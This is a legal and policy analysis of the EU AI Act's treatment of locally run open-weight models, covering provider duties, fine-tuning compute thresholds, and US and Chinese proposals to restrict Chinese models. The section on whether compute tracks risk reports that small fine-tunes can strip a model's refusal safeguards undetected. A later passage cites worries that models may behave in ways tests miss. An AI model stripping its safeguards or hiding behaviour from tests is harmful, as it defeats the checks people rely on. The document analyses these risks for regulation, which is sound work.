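If a user downloads weights from a Chinese company and runs them in a free program written by volunteers, the result is an AI system, but it isn't obvious that anyone is its provider. This matters because two of the duties in Article 50 fall on providers, who must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI and make it mark generated content so that software can detect it.

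The Chinese company supplied a model, not a system. The European Commission accepts that suppliers of free and open-source components, including models and tools, have no duties under Article 50 as long as the component isn't itself an AI system. It only encourages them to build in marking. The volunteers can make the same argument if their program does nothing until somebody adds weights.

The program's suppliers would be in a weaker position if it came with a chat window and fetched a model with one click, because they would be supplying something that works as a system. A company that gives away such an app to win customers is surely its provider. Volunteers who work outside any commercial activity don't place the app on the market, although they might still put it into service by supplying it directly to a business.

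Read literally, the definition covers any user who assembles a system and puts it into service for their own use. This fits an organisation well, because it chooses a purpose, configures the parts and names the tool. The definition fits a private person following a ten-minute installation guide much less well, because installing two files is hardly "developing" a system and the result carries nobody's name or trademark.

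The literal reading would also make the exclusion for personal use hard to explain, since the exclusion removes only deployers' duties. On that reading, a hobbyist could leave a deepfake unlabelled but would have to build machine-readable marking into their own set-up for pictures nobody else sees.

The Commission's account of who counts as a provider has no example of this kind, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question. Organisations probably become providers of the systems they assemble for their own use, while private individuals who install standard parts probably do not. If so, many home set-ups have no provider, and nobody has to make them mark their output as AI-generated.

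The gap matters little when people use the system alone. Someone who has just installed a chat program knows that it is AI, and the duty to inform has an exception for obvious cases. But a home user might set up a local agent, a program that carries out tasks on its user's behalf, to haggle by email with people selling second-hand bicycles. The Commission expects providers to design agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If the home user's agent has no provider, Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell the sellers this.

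### A hobbyist at home

Five users in the EU download the same open-weight model, which can produce both text and images. One, a hobbyist, uses it to write and illustrate fantasy stories. The hobbyist isn't a deployer, so Articles 4, 26 and 27 and the parts of Article 50 that bind deployers don't apply. Article 25 doesn't apply because writing stories isn't a high-risk purpose, and the bans in Article 5 don't cover such stories.

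The European Commission's examples of personal use include students who have AI write their homework. If the hobbyist starts to sell stories every month, the activity becomes professional, but little changes in practice. The literacy duty covers staff and others who use the system on the deployer's behalf, so it does not affect a writer who works alone. Article 50 requires deployers to label deepfakes and certain published texts about matters of public interest, so it does not apply to a story about dragons.

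### A lawyer drafting documents

A lawyer who uses the model to draft contracts is acting professionally. The deployer is the firm, or the lawyer if they practise alone. Articles 4 and 5 have applied since February 2025. Article 4 now requires the firm to support its staff's AI literacy, for instance by teaching them to check citations that a model may have invented. Article 5 does not ban ordinary drafting.

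Articles 25, 26 and 27 will not apply. Annex III covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and apply the law, but not AI that helps a lawyer work for a private client.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A client who receives a contract from the lawyer isn't interacting directly with the AI, and the Commission takes the same view of customer-service staff who use AI to help write replies. If the firm let an agent answer clients' emails on its own, the agent would have to identify itself as AI.

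The duty to label text also does not apply to contracts, because it covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. An article on the firm's website about a new tax could be covered, but the firm would not need to label it if a person had reviewed it and someone held editorial responsibility for it.

The marking duty is more awkward to apply. If the firm put the system together and runs it under its own name, it may be the provider, and Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure their systems mark generated text. Standard editing and changes that leave the substance of the input largely alone are exempt, but drafting a whole contract from a one-line instruction goes further than that. Systems "placed on the market" before August got extra time, until 2 December 2026. A firm's private set-up was never placed on the market, so on a strict reading it did not get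 the extension. Few law firms probably know that this might apply to them.

### A firm ranking job applicants

A firm that uses the model to score and rank job applications is using it for a purpose listed in Annex III, which includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The classification depends on the purpose the firm gives the system, even if the model's publisher never intended that use.

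If the firm started with a ready-made chat app, Article 25 applies. Under that article, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of an existing general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk. If the firm instead combined the weights with its own program, no finished system was already on the market. The firm is then the provider under the ordinary definition, because it developed a system and put it into service for itself.

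Either way, from 2 December 2027 the firm will have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, design the system for human oversight, run a quality-management system, assess whether the AI system complies, and register it in an EU database. The firm must keep the documents for ten years. Smaller companies may use simplified versions of some of the paperwork.

Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplied the model, setting out the information and technical help the provider will get. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the paragraph requires a recruitment agency in Lyon that downloads weights from a Beijing company to have an agreement with that company, which may have hundreds of thousands of other downloaders.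 This seems barely workable for open models. The European Parliament and Council added breaches of this paragraph to the list of infringements that can lead to a fine.

Since the firm uses the system itself, it also has a deployer's duties under Article 26. It must assign competent people to oversee the system, make sure its input data is relevant, watch for problems and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to the system. If it uses the same tool to choose whom to promote, it must first inform the affected workers and their representatives.

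Article 27, which requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, will apply only to recruiters that are public bodies or private companies providing public services. It would cover a city council, for example, but not an ordinary software company.

The firm must already support AI literacy among its recruiters (Article 4) and refrain from using AI to infer emotions in the workplace (Article 5). The Article 5 ban probably extends to job interviews. Article 50 requires disclosure if the system converses with applicants.

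The Omnibus also preserved a transitional rule, Article 111(2), under which the high-risk rules apply to a system put into service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private firm that begins ranking applicants today could therefore avoid Articles 25 to 27 for as long as it leaves the system unchanged. This especially favours local models, because a downloaded copy stays the same, while a hosting company may withdraw or replace its model. A firm that moved to a newer model would probably lose this exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

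### A firm with a public chatbot

A bicycle shop runs a downloaded model on its own server and lets customers talk to it through the shop's website. The shop is the provider because it put the system together and offers it under its own name. If it had bought a chatbot from a software company and used it under that company's brand, the software company would be the provider and the shop would be only a deployer.

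As provider, the shop has had to meet Article 50(1) since 2 August 2026. It must ensure customers are told, clearly and accessibly, that they are dealing with AI by their first interaction. A chat window with the words "AI assistant" at the top would normally do. If children are likely to use the chatbot, they must be able to understand the notice. The shop must also mark the text the chatbot generates. If it opened the chatbot to customers before August, it had until 2 December to add the marking.

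The open-source exclusion doesn't exempt the shop from Article 50, even if every component has a permissive licence, because the article applies to the finished system. The shop must also support its staff's AI literacy under Article 4. Articles 25 to 27 would apply only if the shop gave the chatbot a high-risk task, such as deciding which customers can buy on credit.

The model's ability to generate images creates another problem. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited supplying or putting into service a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The same rule covers child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council mention safeguards such as training models to refuse requests, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. A shop that runs open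 weights can't assume the publisher has done enough of this. A bicycle shop probably doesn't need image generation, so the easiest solution is to switch it off.

### A person making deepfakes

The fifth user makes a realistic video clip of the local mayor appearing to fall off a stage. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers audio and video as well as images, so the clip is treated the same way as a still image. As long as the clip stays on the user's computer, this is personal use, so Articles 4, 26 and 27 don't apply, and neither does Article 50(4), which requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. Article 25 isn't relevant here.

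The exclusion can still apply if the user then posts the clip on social media. The European Commission lists deepfakes that individuals spread on social media "in their personal capacity" among its examples of excluded use. This seems to be a change of position, because Conventus Law, describing the draft guidelines of May 2026, called the exclusion "narrower than it reads".

The user's purpose and earnings therefore matter more than the size of the audience. If the user earns regular advertising income from the account, or made the clip for a political party, Article 50(4) requires a label on the clip. If the clip is evidently satirical, a discreet notice that doesn't spoil it is enough. A platform that only carries the clip isn't a deployer, although it may have duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

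The guidelines don't bind the courts, and this part of them looks open to challenge. Labelling is meant to keep the public from being deceived, and a clip can deceive just as many people whether or not its maker was paid. A court could easily decide that a publicly posted clip is not "purely personal".

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned the use of AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on use applies only where "the deployer" uses the system for that purpose, and the definition of a deployer excludes personal non-professional activity. As worded, Article 5 would therefore cover a photographer who made such images for money but not a person who made them of a neighbour at home. That is an odd result for a ban meant to protect victims, and it leaves private cases to criminal law.

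### Law outside the Act

The Omnibus expressly preserves criminal law and people's rights under national law to their image, privacy and dignity. A country that punishes the same conduct under both the Act and its criminal code must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for one offence. Under a 2011 EU directive, producing child sexual abuse material is a crime even if the maker never shares it. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise publishing manipulated sexual images of people without their consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. Fraud and defamation are offences or civil wrongs whatever software the offender used.

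The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the law firm, the recruiter and the shop because they handle other people's personal data. If they run the model locally, they do not have to send that data to an AI company, but they still need a lawful reason to use it. The recruiter must also comply with anti-discrimination law and the limits on fully automated decisions. These rules already apply, rather than starting in December 2027.

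The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household" activity, which would cover someone who uses a local model to summarise family emails. This exemption is narrower than the Commission's reading of personal use in the AI Act. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about other parishioners on a web page, because the page was accessible to an indefinite number of people. The person who posts the clip of the mayor may therefore be answerable under data-protection law even without a labelling duty under the AI Act. The case is also the best indication of how the court might read the similar words in the AI Act.

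### Detecting a breach on a private machine

National authorities enforce the rules for most systems that users put together themselves. The EU's AI Office supervises a system only if the same company or group made both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities can demand documents and inspect business premises, but they first need some reason to suspect a particular firm, and local inference gives them very little reason to do so.

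At 19.8 tokens a second, the speed Voltgrid News reported for a $4,000 computer, the recruiter's model would take about 67 minutes to write 200-token assessments of 400 applicants, plus some time to read the applications. The computer can run offline, and no hosting company has a record of the work. The logs that Article 26 requires are files on the firm's own disk, which the firm can delete. An ordinary rejection email would not show applicants that a model had assessed them.

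An authority would probably learn of the system from a person. An employee might report it, a works council might ask questions, or an applicant who sued for discrimination might obtain the firm's records. All three happen, but they depend on someone suspecting that AI was involved.

An inspector can easily check the shop's chatbot by opening the website and looking for a notice, even though the chatbot may run on the same kind of machine. The mayor's clip is also visible once it is online, but its maker may be anonymous, and it may be unclear which model produced it or whether the maker was paid. An inspector can't tell from the missing mark that a model wrote the lawyer's contract, because documents written by people have no mark either.

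Marking built into the model would help because it could leave a trace in the output wherever the model ran. The Commission encourages publishers to build it in, but a user who controls the software can often avoid the mark by choosing another program or model.

The 2027 registration and notice duties share this weakness. They will give authorities a list of the recruiters who declared their systems and informed their applicants. A recruiter who did neither would be missing from that list, as would every firm that doesn't use AI.

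## Fine-tuning a downloaded model

Someone who trains a downloaded model further can become the provider of a new general-purpose model under the EU AI Act. The European Commission expects this to be rare. It set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model, which is usually thousands of times more than an ordinary user uses for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as a law firm's old contracts. This adjusts the model's weights, so it behaves somewhat differently, but its size stays about the same. Giving a model standing instructions or letting it look things up in a folder of documents isn't fine-tuning, because the weights don't change.

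### The one-third rule

The Act's recitals accept that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't define how much change that takes. The European Commission filled the gap in its 2025 guidelines. In its view, a person who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because those are hard to measure, it added a numerical indicator:

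operations used for the modification > 1/3 × operations used to train the original

The person doing the fine-tuning often has to estimate the right-hand side. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, and if the publisher has disclosed the number of training tokens, the usual formula gives the total. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, substitutes apply:

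- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, if the original model has systemic risk
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, if it doesn't

These are roughly the lowest values the real threshold could have for each class of model, so a modifier who doesn't know the original figure will rarely face a threshold higher than the real one and may face a much lower one.

At 6 operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens (about as much text as 7,500 novels) uses 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations. The table compares this with the possible thresholds.

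| What the modifier knows about the original | Threshold (operations) | Multiple of the example | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 15 trillion tokens, so 6.3 × 10^24 operations | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5,000 | 5 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 | 79 billion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7,900 | 7.9 trillion |

When someone fine-tunes all the weights, the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, so the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed would finish the billion-token job in about 18 hours. They would need more than ten years to reach the threshold in the first row, but a company with 2,000 such chips could reach it in a month.

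The January 2025 US rule had a more generous allowance for private versions of published models, at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

### What the new provider has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider takes on the basic duties only for the modification. The documentation describes what the modifier changed, and the copyright policy and public training summary cover only the data the modifier added. A modifier based outside the EU also needs a representative there. If the modifier publishes the new version under a qualifying open licence and the model has no systemic risk, the modifier needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

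The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the new version has it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the extra duties for such models. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification, and testing a change separately from the model would make little sense.

The deadline for people who modify a model is less clear. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who substantially modifies such a model now might have to comply before its original developer does. The paper's authors are compliance professionals who advise or work for companies that use AI.

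### Sharing the result, or keeping it

A hobbyist who fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens and posts the result is far below every threshold in the table. The hobbyist may also be acting outside any commercial activity, in which case they aren't placing a model on the market. The US law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines don't settle whether successive modifications count together, and it advises companies to keep a running total. If they do count together, a hobbyist running one such job a week would take 96 years to reach the threshold in the first row.

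A firm that fine-tunes the model on its customer-service records and publishes it under a new name is in a slightly weaker position, even with the same amount of training. Orrick reads the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, as creating an exception to the one-third rule for modified models that a company places on the market under its own name or trademark. If that is right, the rule protects hardly anyone who re-releases a model, since nearly every published fine-tune has its own name. Orrick's reading is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. The Commission probably won't act against the firm for now, but a court could adopt Orrick's view.

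If the firm isn't a provider, the original provider may be responsible for the firm's version. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying this, and suggests contracts that make customers report their changes, submit to audits and pay for any resulting fines. That could work for a company that licenses a closed model to twenty customers. But the publisher of an open model usually doesn't know who has modified it, and such terms could disqualify the model from the open-source exemption. The paperwork for an open model will therefore mostly describe the version its publisher uploaded rather than the versions people use.

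Somebody who fine-tunes a model at home and never shares it doesn't place anything on the market, however much computing they use. But the Commission counts a company's model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for serving customers or that affect people's rights. A bank that trained an open model past the one-third compute threshold and used it to decide on loans could therefore be a provider, even if it never shared the weights. This reading stretches the Act's definition, which requires a "supply" of the model, and the Court of Justice might reject it.

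### Whether compute tracks risk

The rule is based on the assumption that modifications that take more computing change the model more. This is roughly right for new knowledge and skills. For example, teaching a model a language it handles poorly means processing a lot of text, which takes a lot of computing.

Safeguards are different because a little more training can undo them. This isn't surprising, since developers typically train a model to refuse dangerous requests in a comparatively short stage near the end. Özcan and colleagues report that people with access to the weights can alter a model's outputs this way "with minimal cost and effort". They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through small, seemingly harmless changes. Standard evaluations often failed to reveal the damage. Their report summarises other people's experiments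 and gives no figure for how common this is, and in July 2025 they had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. But the finding is enough to show that the assumption fails for this kind of risk, because the modifications involve far less than a third of the original training.

The indicator can also overstate risk. A university that trained a model on trillions of tokens of harmless historical documents could exceed the threshold without making the model any more dangerous.

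The Commission could in principle still act on a modification that used little compute, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and a significant change in systemic risk is enough by itself to meet the underlying test. It seems unlikely to do so in practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and then mentions only the compute criterion. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* also gives only the compute criterion in its summary of the guidelines.

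The Act also leaves a gap around 10^25 operations, the threshold above which it presumes systemic risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards a model's total, since the Act's recitals include it among the activities that enhance a model before deployment. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations, and another company fine-tunes it with 10^24 more. The new version has used 1.05 × 10^25, enough for the presumption. But the company used less than a third of the original model's compute, so it isn't a provider under the indicator, and the original developer's model was below the threshold. Nobody would clearly owe the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission relied on its underlying test.

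### Why the Commission set the line high, and what critics would do

The Commission set the threshold mainly to let companies build on existing models without heavy paperwork, and also to match the obligations to the size of the change. A modification above the threshold will probably have used enough new data to make a copyright policy and a training summary worthwhile. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently. It accepted that few modifications would meet the threshold in 2025, expected more to do so as people use more computing for fine-tuning, and kept the option to change the rule.

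For models with systemic risk, the Commission added that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. This implies that the developer can foresee smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, and should allow for them before publishing. This division of work is sensible, but for models without systemic risk, the Act doesn't require either the publisher or the person who fine-tunes the model to test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning.

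Endal and colleagues object that modifiers may find the computing hard to measure and that the threshold can miss changes that use little computing but have large effects. They prefer to judge a modification by its effect on the model's behaviour and risk, and draw on categories proposed by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg. These categories treat connecting a model to a company's documents as insubstantial, and deliberately disabling its safeguards by changing its parameters as substantial. Endal and colleagues list ordinary fine-tuning as substantial, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the same scheme as dividing fine-tuning into minor and substantial adjustments. A small firm would have trouble knowing which kind of adjustment it had made.

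An effect-based test is closer to what the law is meant to control, but it would be much harder to run. Someone would have to test each modified model, and Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in 2026. People who remove safeguards on purpose are also unlikely to report themselves. The test would help most with companies that damage a model's safeguards by accident and would fix them if they knew.

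Another option is to make the original developer responsible for controlling modifications. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring developers to block fine-tuning above a certain amount of computing, vet customers who want to modify a model, and cut off those who break the rules. A developer can take these steps when customers fine-tune through its own service, but not after people have downloaded the weights. It could still vet people before the download, but a licence that restricts modification would fail the EU's open-source test.

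### Licences that exclude the EU

A publisher can try to avoid EU duties by not licensing its model to people and companies based in the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants individuals domiciled in the EU, and companies with their principal place of business there, no rights in the family's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Red Hat's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page describes the Llama 4 models as "natively multimodal", so the exclusion appears to cover the whole family. It doesn't apply to end users of a product that contains the model.

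The clause probably doesn't free Meta from being the provider, because an exclusion has to be clear and cover products meant for the EU market. But Meta confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that a firm based outside the EU may sell products containing these models to European customers, and may even have its staff in the EU work on them. If a company in Ohio sells such a product in France, the Commission would treat Llama 4 as being on the EU market and Meta as its provider. The licence also disqualifies Meta from the open-source exemption, because the Commission requires exempt models to be available to anyone interested.

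A start-up in Berlin that builds a product on Llama 4 has no licence from Meta to use the model. Meta might also argue that the start-up is the provider because the clause excluded this route to the market. That argument looks weak while Meta permits other routes into the EU, but the guidelines don't cover partial exclusions.

If a publisher excluded the EU completely, the provider would be whichever company built the model into a system and sold that system in the EU or put it into service there. Putting a system into service can include using it only in the company's own office, so a company could acquire a provider's duties without fine-tuning anything. Its duties would be wider than those of a company that had exceeded the one-third threshold, because they would cover the whole model, including training data it had never seen. A hobbyist who ran the same model at home would probably not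 have these duties, since private use of standard parts is unlikely to count as putting a system into service.

Meta has since released an open multimodal model without the restriction. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta designed the 30-billion-parameter model to run locally and released it in August under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that applies worldwide.

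## Proposals to restrict open models, and the arguments over them

No general US law prohibits people from downloading or running an open-weight model, whichever country it comes from. Since January 2025, members of Congress and officials have proposed several measures that would change this or make such models harder to get. Most would classify models by country of origin rather than training compute, because their sponsors worry mainly about Chinese models.

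### Senator Hawley's import ban

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, shortly after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused a sharp fall in American technology shares. The bill would ban "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also ban exports of such technology to China.

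Hawley's bill doesn't mention downloading or define importation, although it borrows a definition of "export" from existing law. In customs law, importing usually means bringing in goods. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the International Trade Commission's power over imported "articles" didn't extend to digital files sent over the internet. The bill's wording is broader and covers software, copyrighted works and trade secrets. People mostly bring these into a country by transmitting them, so a court would probably treat a download from a server in China as an import.

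A download from Hugging Face is a harder case. If the site already holds the file on an American server, a user in Ohio who fetches a copy moves nothing across the border. The importer would then be whoever brought in the first copy, perhaps the Chinese developer or the host. Because the ban covers only importation, it also wouldn't apply to someone who ran a copy downloaded before the ban or got one from a colleague in the US.

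The penalties come from the Export Control Reform Act. Wilful violators could face a fine of up to $1 million and, if they are individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty doesn't require wilfulness and can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. It is unclear from the bill's text whether people who knowingly download models like DeepSeek's would be punished, although wizcazea.pages.dev, an anonymous website, reported that they would be. Knowingly downloading a model also wouldn't normally count as wilful unless the person knew it was illegal.

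Two other parts of the bill could affect people who run models locally. One would ban collaborating on research with Chinese companies and universities, or transferring research information directly to or from them, with fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for organisations. An engineer who worked with DeepSeek's staff to improve one of their models could risk a fine. The other is the definition of technology, which includes graphics processors, memory and hard drives made to run AI. The bill would more clearly ban importing a Chinese-made graphics card built for AI than downloading weights.

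In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, Senator Hawley's office said the bill aimed to cut China off from American ingenuity and end the "subsidization" of Chinese innovation. This reasoning fits paid services and investment better than local inference, because someone who runs a free model offline sends its developer no money or data. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) objected that the bill would stifle American innovation and damage the technical lead it was meant to protect.

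The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The wtfvote.us tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Blacklisting, sanctions and liability for hosts

Trump administration officials considered four narrower measures during 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, and drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Security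 agencies considered a public warning. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four measures. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the discussion, after some of those opponents had left.

By then the administration had made a new accusation, that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended open models and ordinary distillation but condemned covert, industrial-scale distillation as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that did this. On this reasoning, the offence lies in how a developer trained its model, and publishing the weights is lawful.

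An Entity List designation does not seem to block American access to downloadable weights, although Axios reported that it would effectively cut off American access to a company's models without a licence. The list restricts what people may send to a listed company, as Malay Mail (2026) notes in its coverage of DeepSeek, and someone who downloads a file sends the company nothing that export law controls. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, yet Huxiu reports that its GLM-5.2 became the fastest-adopted model that the American cloud company Vercel tracked in 2026. A listing may still deter cautious corporate lawyers.

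Treasury sanctions would go further, because they can forbid Americans from paying a company, providing it services or dealing in its property. Hugging Face might have to close a sanctioned company's account. But the sanctions statute exempts "information or informational materials", a category Congress wrote with books and films in mind. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

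The supply-chain powers could have restricted users most directly, since the executive order behind them covers acquiring, installing and using technology linked to a foreign adversary. But when Commerce used them in 2024 to ban sales and updates of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, it said people who kept using their existing copies would face no penalty. Unlike antivirus software, which soon becomes useless without updates, a model's weights keep working.

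None of these restrictions was in force by late November 2026. The security warning seems to have come closest, since the House committee cites a joint September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, but the advisory is not binding.

The White House also left open models out of its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The framework isn't public, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it expressly doesn't restrict open models once they are released. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, described restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

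### The industry letters

American companies responded to the talk of a ban with two open letters in July 2026. The Little Tech Association organised the first on 22 July, and 179 start-ups signed it. They argued that a full ban on Chinese open models would put many of them out of business, since nearly half of the start-up products surveyed ran directly on such models, according to Huxiu. Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 others issued the second letter two days later, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August.

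The second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), never mentions China. Its signatories argue that open weights lower costs, let customers keep control of their data and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction from closed models. They also concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

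Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and cloud companies rent out machines to run them. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, observed that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic had not signed by August. The OpenAI and Google signatures are some evidence against a charge by David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, that the leading closed laboratories want the government to eliminate their open competitors. But the letter is so general that a company could easily sign it and still lobby for a narrower rule.

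### Government purchasing and disclosure

Congress has made more progress on restricting what the government itself may use. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Agencies would also have to remove any Chinese models they already have. This would affect at least one agency, since a government website for searching proposed regulations used an Alibaba model in September.

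Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. It names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Xiaomi, and extends to models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the Alibaba Qwen model it runs on its own infrastructure, but that version would presumably still count as derived. An inspector could often recognise a compressed copy by comparing weights, but this wouldn't work for a model trained only on another model's answers, because the two share no weights.

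By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that another bill, advancing in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

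AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the newest idea, which is to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but Reuters couldn't establish whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule. The plan is mild, but it would put a duty on companies that merely use a model, possibly including those that run downloaded weights on their own servers. Companies that didn't disclose their use would be hard to catch. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the plan, saying the risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

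### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict exports of its AI models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to giving foreigners access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

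The exemption resembles the American one for published technology, and would not restrict any copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is less clear how the draft would treat new releases. It offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need a licence before first uploading a model. If so, the Chinese government could stop a company in Beijing before the files reach Hugging Face, which the US government can't do. The ministry says that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse.

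The table applies the same four questions to each measure.

| Measure | Who is bound | Triggering act | Threshold | Power over copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley bill | Importers, probably including some downloaders | Bringing AI technology into the US | Developed or produced in China | None |
| Entity List | Anyone supplying the listed company | Sending it controlled items | Company is on the list | None |
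| Treasury sanctions | Americans who deal with the company | Paying, serving or trading with it | Company is on the list | Unclear in law, slight in practice |
| Hosting order | American hosts | Hosting a Chinese model | Chinese origin | Over hosted copies only |
| Supply-chain rule | Sellers, hosts or users, as Commerce chooses | Buying, installing or using | Link to a foreign adversary | Could make further use illegal |
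| FIREWALL Act and Section 1651 | Federal agencies and, indirectly, their suppliers | Buying or using | Chinese developer; derived models in Section 1651 | Agencies would have to stop using them |
| Disclosure plan | Companies | Using a Chinese model | Chinese origin | A duty to report use |
| China's draft | Exporters in China | Sending technology abroad | On the list of 23 and not yet public | None |

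### The security case against Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China make the fullest case for action in their joint report of November 2026. They argue that companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models whose makers are answerable to the Chinese government, that a model may behave in ways ordinary tests don't detect, and that the models give anyone dangerous cyber abilities. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the advice to American companies as a warning against using these models. The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, and penalising illicit extraction.

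The argument about dependence is weaker for downloaded weights than for telecoms equipment, the committees' main comparison, because a supplier can stop servicing equipment but can't take back a file. The committees answer that the terms are changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Under either change, a company would still have the model it had already downloaded, though that model would become outdated.

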